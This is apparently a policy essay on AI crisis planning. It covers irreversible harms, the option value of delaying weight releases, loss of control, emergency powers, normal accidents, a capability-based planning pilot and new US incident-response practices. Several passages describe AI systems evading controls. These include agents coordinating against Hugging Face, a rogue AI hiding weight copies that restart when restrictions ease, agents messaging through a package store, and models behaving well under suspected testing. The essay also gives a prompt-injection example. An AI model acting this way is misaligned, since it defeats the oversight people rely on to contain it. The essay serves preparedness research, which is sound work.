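An inquiry into a crisis is useful only if its lessons can be applied to a later one. American regulators could safely learn from the Flash Crash after it happened because share prices soon recovered.

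All these conditions hold for an outage at an AI provider, and most of them hold for a financial panic. Whether they hold for an engineered pathogen or a loss of control depends on how severe the event is.

### Permanent losses in a surviving society

Nobody can reverse the deaths that COVID-19 caused. But hospitals, laboratories and governments kept working throughout, so societies could still recover, develop vaccines and change their plans for the next pandemic.

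*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) draws a similar line between endurable and terminal harms. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it destroys or permanently cripples them. An event can be endurable for humanity but terminal for some people, as genocide is for those it wipes out. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole, because it would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

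Bostrom classifies a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. Distinguishing endurable harms from those that permanently prevent recovery shows where recovery plans can help, but it does not settle how to divide a budget. A likely pandemic that kills 30 million people might deserve more money than a very improbable extinction.

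The table applies the distinction to AI.

| Outcome | What is permanent | Can people still recover? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model's weights | The copies | Usually, by improving defences |
| A small group uses AI to entrench its power | Possibly the group's rule | Only if some way of removing the group survives |
| Loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse | Deaths and some of the damage | Yes, at enormous cost |
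| Loss of control that is impossible to reverse | The loss of control | No, even if people survive |
| Extinction | Everything people could have done | No |

Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, the developer cannot get them back, because others may have kept copies. But the harm that follows need not be permanent. If criminals use the model to look for software flaws, software companies can use it to find and fix the same flaws. The exception would be a model that helped many people make a weapon that nobody could build a defence against in time.

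Permanence also has some value to defenders who rely on an open-weight model, since nobody can withdraw it.

Entrenched power is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused to fire on crowds, or a foreign army won. A ruler who could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems would depend on fewer people who might refuse. Nobody knows whether such a regime would last forever, but it could no longer end in some of the usual ways.

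Power could also become entrenched during the recovery from some other AI shock, so Gruetzemacher wants to assess a recovery by more than its speed. Restoring electricity would not be enough if doing so concentrated power or left people unable to change course later. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

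### When people cannot regain control

Gruetzemacher borrows his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He treats the two cases as separate planning problems. The extremely costly case calls for a response plan, but no such plan can help when regaining control is impossible, so the only useful preparation for that case is to change conditions beforehand so that control could be regained, even if doing so would be extremely costly.

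Gruetzemacher gives examples of such changes. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no computer can override, and robots could have hardware that stops working unless people regularly renew its authorisation. Both rely on physical or mathematical limits that even a system much cleverer than people could not get round. He admits that his examples have limitations and that it is not obvious any organisation could draw up the full list. Each safeguard would also block only one route to harm, and a clever system might try to persuade the people who control it.

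In his framework, "impossible" covers extinction, but also a world run by AI systems in which people might survive at the margins with no way to change it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), based on a review of 130 works, sorts loss of control into three degrees by severity and persistence. Deviation causes harm too small for a national emergency. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A permanent loss of control that people survive doesn't fit this scheme well, because bounded loss of control can be contained and strict loss of control ends in extinction.

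The Playbook is more useful for less severe incidents. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably count as a "deviation", so an official who used the Playbook's terms would be less likely to mistake it for an existential catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to adversarial AI systems when people can still reverse the loss of control. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can intervene. Automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges suit this case, because the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected. If an AI system is actively working against people, responders should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

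He grades the measures by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as electricity, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Containing a hostile AI may not end the emergency, because the AI might have hidden copies of its weights on consumer devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when restrictions ease. If responders lift the restrictions before dealing with the copies, they may have to contain the AI again. The surest remedies are to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage has come close to threatening humanity's survival.

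The framework's main weakness is that responders may not know which kind of loss they face. The only way to discover that they cannot regain control may be to try everything and fail. The rule for when to escalate is also unclear. In one place, Gruetzemacher suggests acting when the damage to society exceeds roughly the cost of the measure. This might be far too late if most of the damage would come at the end. Elsewhere, he compares the cost of a shutdown with the threat, which makes more sense, although a threat is much harder to measure than damage.

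### No trial and error

A society can't learn from an existential disaster by going through one. Bostrom concludes that the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable for existential risks. People have to anticipate the danger and pay to prevent it before it happens.

Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Others on the project correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, since people have to act on what they know at the time. But the physicists could base their calculation on a well-understood theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

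Planners can also learn from milder events. Bostrom notes that small meteor strikes help scientists estimate the danger from large ones, although he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. AI now falls between these cases, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can cooperate and evade controls, but not what would happen if nobody could switch them off. Planners may therefore learn a good deal about the early stages of a loss of control from frequent smaller AI accidents, but much less about the final stages.

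Some people doubt that the final stages are possible. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that humanity is strong enough to recover from mistakes made in the normal advance of science. The record for AI supports this so far. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, and AISI found no lasting harm from its agents' attacks on real people. The leaks mostly involved things that people can replace, such as passwords. A leak of medical records would have been different, because patients can't change their medical history.

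A record of recovering from past AI incidents is still weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose people have recovered from all of 100 past incidents. If each had a 3% chance of being irrecoverable, there would still be about a 5% chance of recovering from all 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). So we can't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 3% per incident from the record alone, and that risk would be alarmingly high. The record also can't include an incident that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. It is even weaker evidence about future systems that are more capable than the ones it covers.

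### The value of waiting

When a mistake would be permanent, it can be worth waiting to learn more before acting. Two 1974 papers explained why, using decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently changes the natural environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If the government waits, it can still build the road next year, but it can't get the old forest back once the road is built. The option value of waiting is the benefit of being able to use new information before committing.

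The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose that publishing gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Publishing now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

The average is positive, so a developer that looked no further would publish. But suppose it can wait at a cost of 1 and find out which case holds. It then publishes only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth

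0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Now suppose the developer offers the model only through its own servers, where it can recall the model if something goes wrong. If the recall limits the loss to 2, releasing now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

| Choice | Value if the release is permanent | Value if a recall limits the loss to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | 7.6 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 7 | 7 |

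The model is equally likely to be dangerous in both columns, but the better choice differs. Releasing now is better than waiting whenever a recall can keep the loss below 5. That depends on the recall working, and OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July 2026 was incomplete at first.

Irreversibility is not always a reason to wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, separate the value of information from the net benefit of waiting for it. In the example, the information is worth 6, because it avoids a 0.2 chance of losing 30. Waiting costs 1, so its net benefit is 5. The net benefit can be negative even though the value of the information can't. If waiting cost 7, the net benefit would be −1, and the developer should publish at once. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

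The example also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If tests detect only half of dangerous models, and the developer publishes whenever they find nothing, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 − 1 = 4

Waiting is still better than publishing now, unless the tests detect fewer than one dangerous model in six. Detection would be less likely if AI systems behaved well when they suspected they were being tested.

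Sometimes only use can reveal the danger. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, just as an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil. They stress that much depends on how much development is needed to get the information. Suppose the developer can learn everything from a trial with a tenth of its users, which brings a tenth of the gain or loss. If it then releases the model to everyone only when the trial goes well, the plan is worth

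0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4

less whatever the delay costs. A developer can run such a trial on its own servers. It can't publish the weights to a tenth of the world, so the trial has to come first.

Competition reduces the value of waiting. If a rival is certain to publish an equally dangerous model next week, a developer that waits gives up the benefits of publishing sooner, and society suffers the loss anyway. Waiting may then be worthwhile only if the developers agree to do it together.

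### Last resorts against a dispersed AI

If a dangerous AI system has already spread around the world, it is too late to wait for more information. Responders might not be able to find all its copies, and governments might consider measures that affect everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND in November, assesses three such measures. Vermeer chose measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and assumed that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

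One measure, an electromagnetic pulse, had also come up in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. It would require detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude. Vermeer found the effect very uncertain, partly because ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them. The pulse might badly damage power grids, which people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

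Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks this would be very hard to do completely, because the network has many alternative routes and much of it lies outside American control. A capable AI might keep communicating over connections that people could no longer use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

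The third is to release specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two, but it remains speculative. A program that could defeat the rogue AI might need almost as much independence, and its makers might lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be the obvious choice while the AI was still in a few known places. His findings are therefore a reason to act early, but they don't show that a loss of control is hopeless from the start.

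A simple calculation shows how much doubtful effectiveness matters. Let X be the loss if the AI succeeds, p the probability that it will succeed if nobody acts, e the probability that the measure stops it, and K the damage that the measure is certain to do. The measure is worthwhile if

p × e × X > K

Suppose X is 100, e is 20% and K is 10. Then p has to exceed 50%. If the country has stored enough food and medicine to reduce K to 2, p only has to exceed 10%. Gruetzemacher makes this argument without the numbers. He thinks leaders will be more willing to take drastic measures if society can withstand them, and that this willingness might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover.

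Greater readiness to act leads to more mistaken interventions. A government that acts when p is just above 10% will be wrong nearly nine times in ten, and each mistake still causes a loss of 2. Gruetzemacher wants very strong verification before any Class 2 measure, but concedes that such verification may be impossible to get quickly.

The formula also gives strange answers when X is extinction. Bostrom points out that the loss is much greater if future generations count. If X is 100,000 instead of 100, then even with K at 10 the measure is worthwhile when p is above 0.05%, so a faint suspicion could justify cutting off the electricity. The IEET essay compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on the formula alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring small probabilities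 of extinction. K also has to include the chance that the measure itself causes a permanent catastrophe, as it might if the detonations started a nuclear war.

### Precautions with permanent costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that precautions can also do irreversible harm. If a developer delays a model that would have helped doctors, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The OECD likewise notes that in cost-benefit analysis, both the costs of a policy and the harm it is meant to prevent may be irreversible.

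Sunstein's argument defeats any rule that governments should simply avoid irreversible harm, since every choice may cause some. The case for waiting in the publication example still holds, because the loss of 1 can include the harm from delay. Losing lives also differs from losing the ability to change course. If a delay turns out to be a mistake, a government can end it next month, but it can't withdraw published weights.

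Emergency powers are a more troubling case because they can weaken the institutions that would correct a mistake. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. The laws often cover any man-made event that threatens life or property. Many let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor could use the same powers in an AI emergency and keep them after the danger had passed.

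The institute's examples come from COVID-19. A 1945 Michigan law let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down during the pandemic. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. These cases show that emergency powers can be too broad, but they are also examples of recovery, since courts and voters could still limit the governors. An AI emergency would be more dangerous if the government had also gained tools that made it hard for courts or voters to resist.

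The Cato Institute wants states to set limits on governors' emergency powers before an emergency. The law would list which powers a governor could use in an AI incident. Declaring an emergency would require objective evidence, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. The governor could still act in the first hours, but the declaration would lapse quickly, for example after 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.

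These limits could conflict with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep measures against a hostile AI until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Responders may never be able to prove that every copy is gone, so a government that waited for proof could keep its emergency powers forever. But if the powers expired on a fixed date, a hidden copy might only need to stay inactive until then. Requiring the legislature to renew the powers regularly is probably the best compromise, provided that it can extend one restriction, such as a ban on reconnecting certain data centres, and let the rest of the governor's powers lapse.

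## The case that past lessons transfer well

Most plans borrowed from past crises would fail in an irreversible AI shock, but such shocks may be very rare. Many others will probably look ordinary. If an AI scheduling system fails, a hospital needs paper lists, spare staff and a rule for which patients to treat first, much as NHS hospitals did when WannaCry locked their computers.

The argument that most past lessons carry over to AI has three premises:

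1. Most AI shocks will do harm through channels that responders already know, such as computer networks, hospitals, banks and pathogens.
2. Responders mainly treat the consequences of a disaster, which they can do whatever caused it.
3. The main lessons of past crises concern organisation, such as who is in charge and whom to call, rather than the hazard.

If all three are true, AI should remove few of the conditions the lessons depend on. An emergency team needs a working phone list in a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack, and it will need one in an AI shock too. The argument concludes only that most lessons transfer, so the lack of a lender of last resort does not refute it. Anyone who rejects a particular lesson has to show what AI changes.

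### Normal accidents

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these "normal accidents" and attributed them to a combination of complexity and tight coupling. In such complex systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. Tight coupling means that processes move fast, are hard to stop and have little slack. A university is complex too, but it has time to spare and other ways of getting things done, so its failures seldom spread.

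In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND's Brian Jackson applies normal accident theory to AI. He points out that companies are putting fast and unpredictable agents into systems that are already complex and tightly coupled. He expects "a future of inevitable normal AI accidents", costing from millions to billions of dollars but falling well short of a national catastrophe. Together, these accidents could still cancel out much of AI's value to a country.

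Accidents can be inevitable but rare, so Jackson's forecast also depends on how carelessly people deploy AI. He cites agents that have deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive data, and a Deloitte survey of firms that use AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This is reasonable evidence that small accidents will be common, but little evidence of how large the worst ones will be.

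Jackson supports prevention but thinks it will not be enough, so he draws on American civil defence during the Cold War and preparations for terrorism after 2001 for ways to limit the damage. Households could keep some money in an account that their AI agent cannot reach. Firms could cap the number of orders an agent can place in an hour, so that a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. Utilities could keep the ability to run their systems by hand. Most of these measures work without anyone knowing whether a person, a foreign state or an AI system caused the trouble, which is an advantage given how much participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled with attribution.

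Jackson also gives governments a selfish reason to act. Suppose the first country to develop AI gets benefits of 100 a year but has accidents that cost 98, so it gains 2 a year. A rival starts five years later with accident costs 5% lower, so it gains 6.9 a year and overtakes the leader about two years after starting. Only the 5% figure comes from Jackson's own illustration. The result depends heavily on accidents costing nearly as much as AI is worth. If they cost the leader only 20 a year, it would gain 80 and the rival 81, and catching up would take 400 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in better futures.

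Perrow's theory also gives some support to the view that past lessons transfer poorly. He warned that operators and safety systems can make an accident worse while nobody knows what the problem is, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed code that was working. A familiar response may therefore be wrong. Jackson proposes loosening the coupling and adding slack to give people time to understand what is happening. But he acknowledges that some of the most valuable uses of AI need tight coupling and quick reactions, which gives firms a reason to remove the slack that older emergency plans relied on.

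*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary by a historian of hacking, describes a more encouraging precedent. In November 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, accidentally spread to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. System administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence overnight. Five weeks later, officials announced a permanent Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses. The team had four part-time workers, some with no background in security.

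That team and its successors went on to deal with attacks very unlike the Morris worm, which is good evidence that organisational lessons from one hazard can help with different ones. The commentary cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that building trust between teams was harder than solving technical problems. The work was slow. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, responders still had no known contacts in much of the world, and the work continued until about 2005. A government that applies this lesson to AI has to start well before it needs the result.

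### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include important technologies, and compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades because factories and offices took that long to reorganise around it.

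Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that criminals can do harm without first reorganising a workplace. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders without knowing whether AI helped the customer.

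They go further and write that existing defences against bioterrorism will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism. This is too strong. Suppose a screening system stops 99% of dangerous orders. If 100 people try, one gets through, and if AI helps 10,000 people to try, 100 get through. The system works as well as before, but society would need a better one. Screening orders is therefore still a useful lesson, but current screening may not be good enough.

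The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed with them that the economic effects will be slow but disagreed about safety. He thought that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, so governments may have to keep some products off the market.

Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), argues that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. It recommends spending on resilience instead, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The main precedent is computer security, where automated tools that anyone could download have for years been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders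 gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this transition was painful. Attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They also admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, none of which the US government is good at providing. So a lesson can transfer well and still go unused, as the Windows patch did in the NHS before WannaCry.

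Narayanan has since stated the limits of this position more clearly. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he calls threats to humanity's existence a valid worry, though he expects many bottlenecks to delay AI's effects. He and Kapoor do not think the discontinuity has arrived. *At a glance*, their list of essays, includes one from August 2026 with the claim that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research" in its title. That essay draws on two case studies and describes its evidence as early, so it offers little lasting reassurance.

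One of their own recommendations depends on there being no discontinuity. In the 2025 essay they sorted resilience policies into four groups and said that three would help however AI develops. Those three groups include early-warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth, which includes encouraging developers to release open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so being ready to change course helps much less here than with, say, a funding programme.

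### A pilot with 13 capabilities

Most of this debate relies on analogies. In August, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, starting from scenarios and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. The method comes from defence and homeland security, where planners use it because they can't predict which threats they will face.

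The team chose four classes of severe scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each class they picked three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was limited to a few people, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They wanted a varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely ones, so they looked for one to fit each of the eight combinations of answers, preferring the more severe when several fitted. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

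A capability in this method is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that customers are already using. The team listed 65 capabilities. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

- Is it applicable, in that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, in that a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation?
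- Is it necessary, in that the response would fail without it and nothing else could replace it?

They then score how effective it is and how much harm it does to others, each from 1 to 3. Raters write down their reasons before scoring.

The last step is to apply a decision rule, which depends on what the government wants. The team compared five.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
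|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly and has no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

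A no-regret capability helps in most scenarios and does serious damage in none, so the first rule should interest supporters of transfer most. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top two capabilities under that rule and nearly every other. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start on coordination before settling how much risk to accept. They suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking its contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators, which would cost little.

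The results were very different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing AI systems already in use counted in 32% (about nine), more than anything else. So the raters thought coordination usually helps but hardly ever changes the outcome by itself, while containment is needed less often but matters more when it is needed.

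Whether existing institutions could cope depended on the type of scenario. The team calculated that the gap between the capabilities needed and those a government could improvise was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological attacks, but 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. Health services and computer-security agencies already do some of the work needed to handle biological attacks and cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail.

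These findings come from 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice by members of the team that designed the method. That is too few ratings to tell how far independent experts would agree. The ratings are informed guesses for actions no state has ever tried, which include most of those needed to respond to a loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results illustrative. Their scenarios also fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

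Two features of the method may make coordination look more robust than it is. First, the rules overlap. Anything that passes the do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and anything that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. All five rules use the same effectiveness scores, so if the raters scored coordination too generously, it would do well under almost all of them. Second, when raters score a capability, they are supposed to assume that whatever is needed to act on its output is already in place. A crisis committee that decides to isolate a data centre therefore gets credit on the assumption that somebody can isolate it.

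A full test would probably support the transfer argument more than the pilot does, because the pilot leaves out financial panics and failures of a widely used AI model. Familiar remedies, such as central-bank lending for panics and backup systems for model failures, fit parts of both quite well.

### If rare disasters do most of the harm

Even if nearly all AI shocks are ordinary, the few that are not could do most of the damage. Suppose that 99 of the next 100 shocks cost $1 billion each and the other costs $1 trillion. The ordinary shocks then account for 9% of the total cost. If lessons from past crises halve that share, society saves about $50 billion. A new measure that cut the cost of the $1 trillion shock by 5% would save as much.

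Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning because nobody knows the probabilities. Insurers can use past car accidents to price the risk of future ones, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and forecasters' personal estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This matters a great deal in the example. If the disaster is one shock in 10,000 instead of one in 100, ordinary shocks account for 91% of the damage, and the borrowed lessons are easily the better investment.

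Their reply shows that a government can't use expected harm to justify neglecting ordinary shocks, but it doesn't justify the first premise, since not knowing the odds is no reason to plan as if they were low. Jackson sensibly concentrates on moderate accidents while warning against ignoring extreme ones. He notes that moderate accidents may lead to extreme ones. If so, they would give governments an early chance to build defences that help with both.

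The two kinds of event also require some of the same capabilities. In the pilot, 9 of the 13 capabilities were useful in at least one global catastrophe that did not threaten humanity's existence. On these ratings, threats to humanity's existence require those nine and the other four, which are all forms of containment.

### If the source is still active

Treating consequences without regard to cause works best when the cause has stopped. If a storm knocks out 50 electrical substations and crews can repair 10 a day, they finish in five days. If a malfunctioning AI system knocks out the same 50 and keeps disabling 8 a day, the crews gain only 2 a day and need 25 days. If it disables 10 a day, even well-organised crews never finish.

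Jackson himself notes that a power cut caused by AI might look to emergency managers like one caused by a thunderstorm, but clearing fallen trees would not end it. Somebody would have to shut down the AI system destabilising the grid, then clear what he calls "information debris" from the power company's computers. He warns that there might not be time to work out what to shut down. Several customers' systems often share a data centre, and its operator may be unable to tell which one is causing the problem. Responders' authority to cut the power is also less clear for a data centre they merely suspect than for a burning building.

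Those who think past lessons transfer can answer that past responders stopped ongoing harm as well as treating its consequences. Firefighters put out fires, central banks stop bank runs, and security teams evict intruders who are still at work. After the July attack, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. This is standard advice after any intrusion, and it doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker was.

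This is a good answer, but it gives up the claim that the cause doesn't matter and relies instead on past crises in which responders dealt with the cause. Lessons from storms then count for less and lessons from computer security for more. But the security precedents are mostly about shutting an intruder out of one's own systems. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but only OpenAI could stop them. Responders have hardly any experience to draw on for an AI system running on machines that no cooperative company controls.

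### Britain's influenza plan

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the country had been preparing for a pandemic for more than a decade when COVID-19 arrived. Its 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running. The public COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

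Mengesha and colleagues attribute the failure to the plan not anticipating spread by people without symptoms. That can't be the whole explanation, because people with influenza can also infect others before they feel ill. The assumption that spread was unstoppable probably did more damage. A country that does not expect to stop a virus has little reason to build the capacity for large-scale testing and tracing, and Britain had to build most of it during the emergency.

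The case counts against the third premise because it shows that organisation and hazard are hard to separate. The hazard that planners expect determines which laboratories get money, what goes into the warehouses and whom officials practise working with. The United States made a similar mistake after 2001. It derived its list of national emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues report that these scenarios went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

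An AI plan could go wrong in the same way. A government might assume that a rogue agent will always run on its developer's servers. It might then give an official the power to order the developer to switch the agent off, set up a hotline to the company and rehearse the call every year. Even if these arrangements were excellent, they would be nearly useless against an agent built on an open-weight model and running on stolen computers.

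Some of Britain's preparations for pandemic influenza carried over to Covid-19. Ministers based much of the emergency legislation of March 2020 on a bill already drafted for an influenza pandemic. The influenza stockpile supplied masks and gloves, although it contained no gowns. General arrangements carried over better than those that depended on how the virus behaved, which is roughly what we would expect if the transfer argument is right.

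Supporters can also say that "don't plan for a single scenario" is itself an organisational lesson. A British review of the national risk assessment recommended that planners prepare for a wider range of scenarios, and the pilot's method is meant to follow that advice. But choosing a good range takes some knowledge of the new hazard. Officials who know only past crises may not think to include an AI agent that hides copies of itself, so applying organisational lessons from those crises also requires people who understand AI.

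### How far the argument reaches

Past lessons transfer well enough that, for most AI shocks, such as a model outage, a financial panic or an attack by people, planners should start from existing arrangements and ask what AI changes. Duties such as choosing who leads, keeping contact lists current and protecting urgent services hardly depend on the cause. Designing a separate emergency system from scratch would waste decades of experience.

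The argument is a much weaker guide to how much protection those arrangements give. Most lessons can transfer while most of the danger remains, if the missing lessons are the ones needed to stop an active AI system. The pilot gives a rough idea of what is missing. Four capabilities were needed only for the threats to humanity's existence: containing computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. If fuller ratings confirmed this, governments could borrow most of their plans and limit original work to a short list of capabilities. Those capabilities are hard to develop, though, and a good committee cannot replace any of them.

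## Borrowed lessons in current AI crisis plans

Governments have begun to adapt their emergency plans to AI. On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. The agencies are NIST, the national standards agency; NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects government networks; and CISA, which helps companies and public bodies defend theirs. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new term.

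In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to fold AI incidents into existing doctrine. The agencies then openly based the practices on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling computer incidents.

### Incidents in which the AI system is the source

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and so compromise the rules or safeguards that limit their task or keep people in charge. These rules can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never forbade it in writing. A near-miss doesn't compromise the rules or safeguards but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when agents were using a package store as a message board, would have counted as at least a near-miss.

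Some events are both cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, and control incidents, in which the AI system is the source.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses an AI model to steal a hospital's records | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company on its own initiative | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator never authorised | Not necessarily | Yes |
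| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking passwords | Yes | No |
| A faulty update takes a model offline | Usually not | No |

Responders' first step should depend on whether the AI system is the target of an incident or its source. SecurityWeek reported that CISA's first exercise on AI incidents, in June 2024, dealt with threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and the systems connected with it. Responders who think of the AI as the target will try to get it running again. If it is the source, they have to stop it, and restoring it from a backup may bring back the same behaviour.

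Whether an event meets the definition of a control incident also depends on its cause, which responders may not learn until late. Suppose an agent booking a trip breaks into an airline's computers. It may have chosen this as the quickest way to finish, or it may have read a web page where an attacker had hidden instructions. The airline sees the same intrusion either way, but only the first case is a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the exclusion of the second case a blind spot. Ordinary cybersecurity guidance applies to that case, but a company with separate procedures for the two might well start with the wrong one.

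The definition covers only one of the four kinds of AI shock, unauthorised action by agents. A panic could qualify if agents caused it by trading outside their instructions, but a model outage or an attack by people would not.

### Ten practices in five stages

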